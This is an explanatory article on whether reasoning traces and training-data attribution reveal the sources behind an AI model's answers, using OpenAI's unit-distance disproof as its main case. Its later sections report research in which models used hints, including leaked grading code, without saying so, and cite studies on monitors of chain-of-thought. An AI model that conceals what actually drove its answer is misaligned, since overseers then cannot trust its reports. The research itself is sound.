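# Reasoning Traces and Training-Data Attribution as Evidence of a Model's Intellectual Sources

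## What counts as a source of a model's answer

Reasoning traces and training-data attribution are two kinds of evidence about where an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output came from. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text a model generates before its final answer. Training-data attribution is any method that estimates how much particular training examples affected a given output. People use both to try to find out whose work a system drew on when it produced a proof, an argument or an idea.

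The question became pressing in 2026, when AI systems began to solve famous open problems and some mathematicians asked whether their own unpublished work had helped. One of these problems was whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a solution and denied having seen the work of two mathematicians who were pursuing related questions, but it could not rule out that data from the two mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models.

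That answer correctly distinguishes seeing a work from training on it. The word "source" covers several relations between an earlier work and a new text, and telling them apart requires a rough understanding of how the systems work.

### Training and reasoning traces

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the preceding text and on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers set by training. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real word more probable. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's completions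 are close to random early in training and become sensible after it has trained on enough text.

Each document thus slightly changes weights that the other documents change too. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. A twenty-page paper of about 15,000 tokens would make up less than two billionths of it. OpenAI adds that its models keep no copies of their training texts. That is true in the sense that the weights contain no files, but a model can still reproduce some passages. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, by the mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026), cites experiments in which targeted prompts drew verbatim training text out of a model.

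After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model by repeating the procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers that people have written. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the weights shift to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A skill learned this way may have no source document, since the training material is largely the model's own attempts and their scores.

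Conversations with users can also become training data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding tool, as possible training data, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. By default the company does not train on what enterprise customers type or receive, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The same summary lists synthetic data, which is text generated by other models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. So a new model could in principle learn an idea from a paper or conversation that was not in its own training data, if an older model learned the idea there and restated it in synthetic text.

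A reasoning model is a language model that writes a trace before it answers. In the trace, it may set out a plan, try a calculation, find an error and start again, sometimes for many pages. Each token of the trace becomes part of the input for generating the next, so the model works from the trace when it produces its answer. But the trace is not a mechanical log of the computation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over the contents of its trace than its predecessor had.

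### Two routes: context and weights

An earlier work can influence a model's answer through the context, which is the text the model reads while answering, or through the weights. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey of the field, defines context as the token sequence visible to the model during generation. The context includes the user's prompt, any web pages the model has retrieved, the results of tools it has run, and messages from other AI agents. Material in the context is an in-context source. A training source shaped the weights and is no longer visible to the model.

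The rest of this section uses an invented example. A mathematician asks a model to prove a theorem about networks, and the proof depends on a lemma (a small result proved on the way to a larger one) about cutting a network into tightly connected pieces. Ilse Brandt published that lemma in 1983, in a short note in a minor journal. In one version, the model searches the web, opens a scan of Brandt's note and uses the lemma it finds there. In the other, the model has no web access, but the note was among its pretraining texts, and the model produces the lemma from its weights. The proof could be identical in both versions.

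A retrieved page leaves a log entry with an address and a time, while pretraining leaves only Brandt's tiny share of the changes to the weights. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) base a scale of blame on this difference. A user who pasted in the earlier paper and failed to cite it is plainly negligent. If the model found the paper by search, the source can be traced, at least in theory. If the idea came from the weights, everyone involved may be unable to see where it originated.

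Some work is hard to assign to either route. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), a study of how models use the material they receive, classifies content as contextual if the input entails it and as parametric (held in the weights) otherwise. This definition has the advantage of assuming nothing about a model's internals, but it doesn't identify what caused the model to produce the content. If Brandt's note was in both the training data and the model's input, the lemma counts as contextual even if the model would have produced it from its weights anyway.

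Teams of agents make it even harder to separate what comes from a model's weights from what comes from its context. OpenAI's fluid-flow proof came from a group of about 10,000 agents that could message one another and read a cached copy of the internet. One agent might produce Brandt's lemma from its weights and send it to a second agent, for which the lemma is then an in-context source. Someone who inspected only the second agent's context would find the first agent's message but no mention of Brandt.

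Dates can sometimes rule out training data as a source. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1, so if a lemma first appeared anywhere in August 2026, the model would ordinarily have to get it from the context or work it out itself.

### Five statements about a source

With the routes apart, the claims that people make about Brandt and the model's proof come down to five.

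1. Antecedence: an earlier work, Brandt's note, contains the lemma.
2. Exposure: the note, or text derived from it, was in the model's training data.
3. Reading: the note was in the model's context while it answered.
4. Dependence: without the note, the answer would have been different.
5. Credit: whoever publishes the proof owes Brandt an acknowledgement.

Any of these can hold while the next one fails. If Brandt's journal survives only on paper in a dozen libraries, the lemma has an antecedent that no web crawler could have collected. If the note was in the training data and the model had no web access, there was exposure without reading. (The reverse happens too, when a model opens a page that postdates its training.)

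Models read sources without relying on them more often than one might expect. The model might open Brandt's note after its trace already contains a full proof of the lemma, or open the note and then take a different approach. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that language models often ignore the context they receive, since it can conflict with what they learned in training. In the *Lost-in-the-Later* experiments, reasoning models used the supplied context least of all. A log showing that the model opened a page therefore proves little more than access.

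By ordinary scholarly convention, a source can affect an answer without deserving credit. Suppose a model took only a textbook definition of connectedness from a web page, and would have written a different proof with a different textbook definition. No mathematician would cite the page, even though it changed the answer. Credit also comes in degrees, such as authorship and citation. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) rejects listing as authors the mathematicians whose work went into a model's training data, which leaves open whether some of them deserve a citation.

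Of the five, dependence is the hardest to state, because a claim that the answer would be "different" "without" a source has to specify what counts as different and which texts are removed. The wording might change while the lemma stays, or the lemma might disappear while the model still proves the theorem by another argument. If forty later textbooks repeat Brandt's lemma, deleting her note from the training data would probably change nothing, but deleting all forty-one texts might change a great deal. Earp and colleagues argue that influence rises with prominence, from tenuous for one obscure article to likely for a paper well known in its niche to near certain for the Bible. That seems right for a work taken together with everything that repeats it, but the reverse can be true of a single copy, because removing one copy matters least when there are many others.

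Mossel offers a simpler test. He writes that the same lemma is evidence of reasoning or of plagiarism depending on whether one can point to a near-duplicate in the training data. Finding one would show that the model was exposed to the lemma, and a close match in wording would make it likely that the answer depended on that source. But if the lemma is short and a competent mathematician could prove it in an afternoon, a near-duplicate would not establish whether the answer depended on it.

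### Independent rediscovery

Two people sometimes discover the same theorem independently, and a model can do something similar. Earp and colleagues allow that a model with a general grasp of a subject might arrive at an obscure author's idea even if that author had never written. This is hard to show because nearly every idea worth rediscovering is already in the training data.

One approach is *unlearning*, a procedure that suppresses a chosen piece of knowledge in a trained model. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a known result and the material connected to it, then testing whether the model can derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on 20 classic computer science algorithms. They suppressed each algorithm with reinforcement learning,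 rewarding readable answers that revealed nothing about it. They then gave the model 128 tries at a programming task that required the suppressed algorithm, with a time limit to rule out slower methods.

Without hints, 11 of the 20 algorithms were recovered by at least one of the three models. One model recovered Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths in 88 percent of tries, and another did so in 56 percent. The nine algorithms that no model recovered, including Strassen's fast matrix multiplication, were mostly the harder ones.

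The successes are weaker evidence of rediscovery than they look, because unlearning may leave remnants of the algorithm in the weights. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit. They also found that blocking words from the algorithm's name, without any unlearning, cut recovery by 19 to 39 percent, which suggests that the models rely heavily on familiar cues. The failures are weak evidence about the strongest systems, because the largest model that went through unlearning had 12 billion weights, and nobody would expect it to solve open problems in mathematics.

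Researchers' results are also less independent when they use the same model. Scientific American described a near collision in work on unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to make encrypted messages impossible to copy. Separate researchers reached proofs at almost the same time with the help of one model. The researchers may never have communicated, but the same model contributed to their proofs, so the coincidence is weaker evidence that the field was already close to the idea than it would have been if they had worked without AI.

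### When credit is owed

Published work normally deserves scholarly credit simply because it came first. The European Mathematical Society's *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2025) requires authors to check carefully whether their results are new, include all appropriate attributions and correct omissions promptly. These duties apply however the author arrived at the result. The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines (2005) do not accept ignorance of widely disseminated results as grounds for claiming independence. Brandt's note is obscure, so that rule might not cover it, and an author who missed it after an honest search has done nothing shameful. But once someone points it out, the author should cite it, whether the model retrieved the lemma, recalled it or found it afresh.

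The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks mathematicians to make a proactive effort to find and credit the sources behind a result, because AI tools attribute ideas poorly. If mathematicians cannot attribute a result satisfactorily, the declaration asks them to say so in the paper.

Earp and colleagues give more weight to causation. On their account, an earlier author has a clear grievance if her work helped to shape the output, and a doubtful one if the match was luck. The disagreement depends on the purpose of credit. The American Mathematical Society says correct attribution benefits the creator, whose career may depend on recognition, and lets the community know when and where an idea entered mathematics. Luck might weaken Brandt's claim to a reward, but it doesn't change the historical record,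 which a literature search can establish without any examination of the model's internals.

An accusation of plagiarism, by contrast, depends on how the idea reached the accused. The European Mathematical Society defines plagiarism as publishing, as one's own, results "learned of" from others, and the American Mathematical Society's guidelines speak of "knowing presentation". A user who has never heard of Brandt fits neither description well. Mossel drops the requirement of knowledge and calls the uncredited reproduction "automated plagiarism". Earp and colleagues keep the older meaning and conclude that, in their own example, the person in Brandt's position loses credit although no one plagiarised her.

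Now suppose Brandt never published the lemma. She pasted a draft containing it into a chatbot in the spring, and in the autumn the company behind the chatbot announced a proof that uses the lemma. No literature search could have found her draft. If she can date it, she may have a claim to priority or shared credit, and the American Mathematical Society asks authors to credit unpublished material. But the company took her lemma only if her draft, or something derived from it, reached the model by one of the two routes and made a difference to the proof.

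That charge is harder to sustain if the matching idea was already public, because the model could have learned it from the public source. The mathematician Andreas Thom discussed certain techniques at length with ChatGPT before an OpenAI model used them in a proof. He asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on his conversations and, separately, whether it had access to them while solving the problem. But the techniques were already in print, and Thom wrote in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* (2026) that their appearance in the proof was no evidence that his conversations had influenced the model.

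## Whether a published trace is the reasoning that produced the answer

A published reasoning trace may be unreliable evidence for someone who suspects that a model used their work. The company may have rewritten the trace before publishing it, and even the original text may be a poor record of the computation that produced the answer.

### Rewritten traces

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept the raw traces private and showed users a model-written summary. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Anthropic did something similar with its Claude 4 models in 2025, using a separate model to write the summaries. A rewritten trace is any summary, abridgement or reconstruction that a company publishes in place of the original.

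Rewriting is a particular problem for evidence about sources. A summariser that cuts fifty pages to two can easily drop a remark such as "I think Brandt proved something like this", because readers can follow the mathematics without it. The summariser could also add Brandt's name where the original had only the lemma. A reader without the original can't detect either change.

OpenAI published rewritten traces with some of its mathematical results in 2026. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points, and offered readers an "abridged version" of the model's chain of thought. The document is titled *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, and its abstract describes it as "a rewritten summary". These descriptions differ, because an abridgement keeps the wording of the passages it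 doesn't omit, while a rewritten summary may keep none of the original wording. The one-sentence abstract doesn't specify who or what rewrote the trace, or how much they cut.

In August the company released ten more results. Each came with what OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls "a model's narration of its thinking process". Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, describes the narration as a PDF in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from traces that OpenAI did not publish. A reconstruction is further from the original trace than an abridgement is, because its writer already has the finished proof. It can leave out dead ends and make a step that began as a half-remembered theorem look like a deduction. Outsiders cannot check whether that happened in these ten documents. Willison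 welcomed the openness but asked for the prompts, which OpenAI had published for the May result.

The October release was much larger, and most of it came with no trace. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI calls these summaries "reasoning traces", and the objection is fair because a reader could easily take the label to mean the original text. For the other 362 problems, outsiders have the finished papers and, in many cases, a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A certificate can establish that a proof is correct, but it does not show where the ideas came from.

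### The unit-distance disproof

The May result is the best case for comparing a trace with its possible sources. OpenAI published the prompt, the model's final response and a rewritten trace of several hundred thousand characters. It also gave early access to nine mathematicians, who wrote their own account of the ideas in the proof.

The problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős scaled a square grid so that many of its diagonals had length 1. This gave n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c, which grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, then raised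 the exponent to an explicit 1.014.

The proof uses number theory, which is already connected to the problem in Erdős's grid. We can treat the grid's points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The prime 5 factors into Gaussian integers as (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, a point at distance 1 from zero. Every further prime that factors this way adds another choice between a factor and its mirror image, so s primes give about 2^s vectors of length 1. But each prime also enlarges the common denominator, which makes the grid finer and adds points. In Erdős's construction, the extra points cancel nearly all of the gain.

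The model replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number systems called number fields. The degree of a number field measures how much larger the field is than the ordinary fractions. A single prime can split into many factors in a field of high degree, so a fixed set of primes yields more directions as the degree grows, while the denominator stays the same.

To make this work, the model needed infinitely many fields, of growing degree, whose integers don't become too thinly spread. The chosen primes also had to split completely in every field. Factors in such fields are usually ideals, which stand in for numbers where ordinary factorisation fails, so the model also had to handle products of ideals that need not correspond to any number.

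*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, traces the solutions to earlier work. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 that suitable infinite towers of fields exist. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna published a method in 2021 for cutting such towers down so that chosen primes split in every layer. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh used a counting argument for the ideals in 2007. If there are far more products of ideals than classes to sort them into, many products must share a class, and the ratio of any two of those is an actual number.

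Alon and colleagues qualify how close these antecedents are, attributing the ideas to the three groups "at least in retrospect" in their abstract. The counting argument resembles Ellenberg and Venkatesh's only in outline, since they needed one such number and the model needed many. They also credit Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan with part of that idea. The model's way of cutting the tower was a weaker version of the 2021 method.

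#### What the trace contains

The rewritten trace starts from Erdős's grid. The model tries to improve on it with separate copies, hypercube patterns and roots of unity, but finds each too weak. It also tries and fails to prove the conjecture. The next step is to note that the coordinates in any best arrangement can be taken to be algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients), though perhaps of enormous degree. The trace describes that degree as possibly "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". The paragraph ends with "Number fields deserve a closer look."

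The model goes on to ask whether a field of higher degree could give more directions of length 1 for the same denominator. It imagines the prime 2 splitting completely in such a field and arrives at so many unit distances that known theorems rule them out. It infers that the factors must be very large, and that this is a cost it has overlooked. A tower with "bounded root discriminant and a fixed prime splitting completely" might keep the cost under control, it suggests. (The root discriminant measures how thinly a field's integers are spread.)

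That is close to the construction in the final proof, and the model does not attribute it to anyone. It writes, "I do not know a ready-made theorem here," and then spends many pages on a different use of number fields. At one point it dismisses the whole approach as "a serious stress test rather than a solution".

The first nineteen pages contain many names. Larry Guth and Nets Katz appear, and so do Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter, mostly because their theorems limit what any construction could achieve. The model also writes that a "MathOverflow-style" example refuted one of its guesses. The text doesn't identify a page on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians answer one another's questions, or show whether the model looked up the example or remembered it. The seven people behind the 1964, 2007 and 2021 work are not named in those pages. We can conclude little from their absence,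 because the model hasn't yet settled on its towers. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, locates the crucial idea in a later paragraph.

The final response is better evidence than the trace, because OpenAI printed it verbatim and in full in *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reported that OpenAI had not released the model's original output, but that is true only of the trace. In the response, the model writes that it will use "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument", and it later uses an estimate of Shafarevich's. It does not name any author of the 2007 and 2021 papers.

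OpenAI's exposition of the proof, which follows the response, does cite Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. It describes the tower construction as a special case of a method that Hajir and Maire published in 2001. But OpenAI explains that the references were "added afterward", so they are evidence of what the editors recognised in the proof rather than of what the model used. Even the edited paper's reference list omits Ellenberg and Venkatesh.

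#### Did the model use the earlier papers?

Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the chain of thought "likely indicates" that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Melanie Matchett Wood is more concerned with the missing references. If a human author had left them out, she writes, mathematicians would assume the author didn't know the earlier work and had found the ideas independently, but they can't assume this of a system that is "in some sense 'familiar'" with all of it.

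One detail of the proof counts against direct copying from the 2021 paper. The model used a limited number of splitting primes and had to balance that number against the size of its fields. The 2021 paper shows how to get infinitely many splitting primes in one tower, which would have made the balancing unnecessary. Alon and colleagues call the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle" for this reason. A model working directly from the 2021 theorem would probably have used the simpler argument. The harder one is better explained by an older source, or by the model deriving the cutting step from Golod and Shafarevich's theorem, although a partial memory of the 2021 paper could also have produced it.

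The mathematicians also remark that consequences of this kind are widely used. So it is hard to tell whether the model depended on one particular paper, just as it is with Brandt's note and the forty textbooks that repeat her lemma, because removing one text might have changed nothing.

If Hajir's name appears at the point in the trace where the model cuts its tower, it may have been in the original, which would mean the model had at least connected the method with its author while working. But whoever rewrote the trace may have added the name, and then it is no better as evidence than a citation added by an editor. If the name is absent, the rewriter may have removed it, or the model may have used the method without naming anyone, as mathematicians often do with familiar results. Readers can't tell from the published document which of these happened.

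Rewriting also affects what people infer from the trace as a whole. Shankar observes that a "significant majority" of the model's thoughts are attempts at a counterexample, and takes this as a sign of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots or a liking for constructions. The sentences about number fields that the nine mathematicians quote appear word for word in the version OpenAI published, so either the mathematicians were reading the rewritten version or the rewriting left those sentences alone. If Shankar read the rewritten version, the proportions he noticed depend partly on what was cut.

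The rewritten trace seems more reliable as a guide to why the model made particular choices. The nine mathematicians were puzzled that the model had built its towers in steps of three, since steps of two give a slightly simpler argument. They found a line in the chain of thought about "nuisances" that arise with twos and disappear with threes. The final response, which nobody had rewritten, contains much the same reason. That agreement is some evidence that the rewriting preserved the substance of the mathematics, at least on this point.

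### Testing whether the trace matters

An original trace would still leave the harder problem of how faithful it is, meaning how fully it reports the factors that produced the answer. Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, saw no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model explores ideas less efficiently than people do, but he allowed that "a lot of additional 'actual thought'" might lie behind each step. The model does a large amount of computation to produce each token, and only the token enters the trace.

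Researchers test whether an answer depends on its trace by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the classic versions of these tests on a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace short after one sentence, then after two, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. If it gives the same answer after one sentence as after twelve, the other eleven probably made no difference. In another test, they inserted a mistake into a rewritten version of one sentence and let the model continue. If the final answer stays the same, the model may not have been relying on that sentence.

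They also had a model paraphrase the opening of the trace before the original model continued it, to check whether the exact wording held hidden information. Accuracy hardly changed, so the wording itself seemed to carry little that the model needed. This suggests that rewording alone does limited harm to the mathematical content of a rewritten trace. The test did not examine the effect of a company deleting or adding passages.

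The results of cutting the trace short depended heavily on the task. On three of the eight question sets, including two on school science, the trace changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time.

These tests can mislead. A model that recovers from an inserted mistake may have corrected it without comment, which would mean that it was using the trace. A model that answers correctly after one sentence might have been guessing, and the remaining sentences could have turned that guess into a justified answer.

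#### When the model has settled on its answer

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) looks inside two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, for the point at which each settles on an answer. It uses probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict the answer long before a reader of the trace could. Stopping the model once a probe's confidence was high reduced token use by up to 80 percent at similar accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the reduction was at most 30 percent.

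So on the easy questions, the model generated much of the trace after its answer was effectively settled. But some of the trace did reflect ongoing reasoning, since changes of direction and statements of realisation occurred almost entirely in answers where the probes also detected a large shift.

This kind of timing could help identify a model's sources. If Brandt's name first appeared after the model had already settled on her lemma, the name would probably be a label the model added afterwards. But a probe for a multiple-choice question only has to choose among a few options. Because a proof has no such list, a probe would need another way to detect that the model had settled on a particular lemma.

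#### Which steps depend on which

Other researchers measure how much each step affects the later ones. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter model on difficult competition problems from the MATH dataset. They had the model repeatedly replace a sentence and finish the solution, then compared the final answers with those it reached when the original sentence was kept. They also blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured how its predictions changed in every later sentence, which gives a score for each pair of steps. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to matter more than routine calculations.

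In the unit-distance case, someone with access to the model could use this method to test whether the remark that number fields deserve a closer look led to the towers. The scores would cover only links within the trace. A strong link between two sentences could arise because the model learned both from the same paper or because it worked out the second from the first.

Even a trace that helps the model may not mean what it appears to mean. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every step. The models often found a correct path after writing an invalid trace, and models trained on traces from other mazes did about as well as models trained on the right ones.

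The maze result does not apply directly to mathematical proofs. The maze models were small, were trained for a single artificial task, and did not have to justify their answers. The unit-distance model's final response had to contain a complete argument, which mathematicians then checked. Still, the maze result is a good reason not to infer from a correct answer that the trace before it was sound.

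### Hard problems

A serious reply to these doubts is that a model can do only limited computation for each token, so a long calculation in which each step depends on the last has to pass through the text. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes traces that rationalise an answer from traces that help to compute it. When the researchers made tasks hard enough that the model needed its trace, the model had to reveal its reasoning to someone monitoring the text.

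The other experiments showed the same pattern, with the trace mattering more for algebra problems than for school science, and more for GPQA-Diamond than for MMLU. The unit-distance problem is far harder than any of these. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, the model solved it only about half the time even with its largest token allowance.

Understanding AI also reports that Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, got a weaker model, GPT-5.5, to disprove the conjecture by giving it a small hint. Gowers had speculated that an expert might get a long way if told to look for a counterexample and then to generalise the best known construction. Will Sawin suggested to him the further hint of using fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. If a few words can replace much of the search, then having the right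 idea in the text makes a large difference to what a model can do next. That makes it more plausible that the ideas in the original trace helped produce the answer.

This is a good argument for treating the trace of a hard proof as a record of its mathematical steps, but a much weaker one for treating it as a record of where those steps came from. A model has to write down an intermediate result to build on it, but it can use a theorem without naming its source. Recalling a theorem may also take very little visible reasoning, like answering the MMLU questions.

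In its final response to the unit-distance problem, for example, the model cut its towers using the result that it could impose extra conditions on them without reducing a certain count of generators. It stated this result in full because the proof depends on it, but called it one of "two standard facts" and gave no source.

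## Whether traces disclose the sources placed in front of the model

We can't tell from one missing source in the unit-distance proof how often models leave out sources that mattered, and nobody knows for certain which papers mattered in that case. Researchers avoid these problems by putting a hint in the prompt to serve as the source. They check whether it changes the model's answer, and then look for it in the trace.

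### The hint experiment

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model switched to C, Young counted the hint as having influenced it, and a classifier (a program that gives a yes or no answer) checked whether the trace acknowledged the professor. Across five kinds of written hint, models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases.

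The disclosure rate is the share of these cases in which the trace mentions the hint. As a conditional probability, it is

P(the trace mentions the hint | the hint changed the answer).

The condition excludes questions where the model ignored the professor's hint. It is also the method's weak point, because the experimenter sees only that the answer changed after the hint was added. A model that picks its tokens partly at random will sometimes change its answer regardless of the hint, and then there is no influence for the trace to disclose.

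Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, correct for this by assuming that chance changes are spread evenly over the options. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. When hints are added, 20 answers change to the hinted option and 8 change to one of the two remaining options. If chance explains those 8, it should also explain about 4 of the changes to the hinted option, leaving 16 attributable to the hint. If 8 of those 20 traces mention the hint, the disclosure rate rises from 8/20, or 40 percent, to 8/16, or 50 percent. With four options, the correction divides the raw rate by 1 − q/(2p), where p is the share of answers that change to the hinted option and q is the share that change to another option.

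The standard correction assumes that chance changes of answer are spread evenly across the options, which is a poor assumption when the hint is correct. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that it ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the GPQA questions without a hint. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second prompt had contained a correct hint, those 16 changes would have appeared to result from it, and the standard correction would have removed too few of them.

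### Disclosure by type of hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, with models that explained their answers only when prompted to. They either reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always (A), or added a suggested answer to the prompt. Both changes influenced the models' answers, but the explanations rarely mentioned them.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Four of the six hints were innocuous: a user's opinion, an answer scripted as the model's own earlier reply, a black square marking one option, and metadata listing an answer. The other two, leaked grading code and a message about unauthorised access, offered information the model wasn't supposed to have, and the models disclosed these less often. Anthropic's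 published rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 60 percent for a hint styled as an opinion to zero for one styled as grading code, although METR found that such figures change with small details of presentation.

Young's results were in nearly the opposite order. The table gives the rates from two classifiers. The first searches each trace for set phrases and passes any trace without a match to three language models, which vote. The second is Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

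| Hint | Changed answers | Phrase search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata listing an answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed the illicit answer key more often than any other source in the table, even though Chen and colleagues found that models were least likely to disclose sources of this kind. The most likely explanation is the difference in wording. Young's version explicitly told the model to use the information, and its grading hint was in plain English, whereas Chen and colleagues used a snippet of code. The table therefore doesn't give a fixed disclosure rate for each kind of source.

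The rate also varied widely between models. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, it was 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. Two models from different developers, each with 32 billion weights, had rates of 56 and 81 percent.

### How the classifier changes the rate

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compares three classifiers on the same 10,276 traces. The overall disclosure rate was 74.4 percent with a phrase search, 82.6 percent with the search followed by a vote, and 69.7 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The models' ranking also depends on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with the search and vote, at 98.9 percent, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3 percent.

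Most of the disagreement is about what counts as disclosure. In 883 of the 2,034 professor cases, the search and vote counted the trace as disclosing the hint while Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened in only 2. Nearly all of these 883 traces mention the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 treated the mention as incidental. Yet the experiment included only cases in which the answer changed when the professor's opinion was added. Some answers may have changed by chance, but dismissing every passing mention would still have been wrong in many of these cases. Even a casual mention is therefore a useful lead when trying to find whose work a model used.

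*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports the experiment on thirty models and includes traces on which two judges disagreed. In one, DeepSeek-R1 considers an elderly patient who refuses insulin and understands that she will die. The model argues at length that the hospital should respect her refusal (option C), but notes several times that a leaked grading function accepts only B, a court-appointed guardian. It then answers B, with a justification that leaves out the grading function. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the trace disclosed the hint, because the model's own reasoning favoured C, but Claude 3 Opus judged that it did not, because the model had argued against relying on the function.

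I think Claude Opus 4.8 judged this trace better, but the disagreement affects more than one trace. With Claude 3 Opus as judge, the rate for DeepSeek-R1 was close to the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues had published. With Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, it was much higher. Young's figure for the same model was 74.8 percent. Part of the apparent difference between experiments, or apparent progress between generations of models, comes from using different judges.

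### Hints that are right

Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers. A source in mathematics is normally right, so a model that uses Brandt's lemma has no conflict between the lemma and its own calculations to explain. Correct hints are therefore a better comparison, and models disclose them less than wrong ones.

In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave R1 445 puzzles about the order of objects in a row, each with a developer's note that the answer was (A). R1 mentioned the note in its trace in 283 of the 299 cases where the note was wrong (94.6 percent), but in 2 of the 146 cases where it was right (1.4 percent).

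These percentages count every puzzle, including those where the answer stayed the same, so they are not disclosure rates. The model could solve 444 of the 445 puzzles without a hint, so it rarely needed a correct one. When a wrong note changed the answer from the correct option to (A), the trace mentioned the note in 30 of 31 cases, a disclosure rate of 97 percent.

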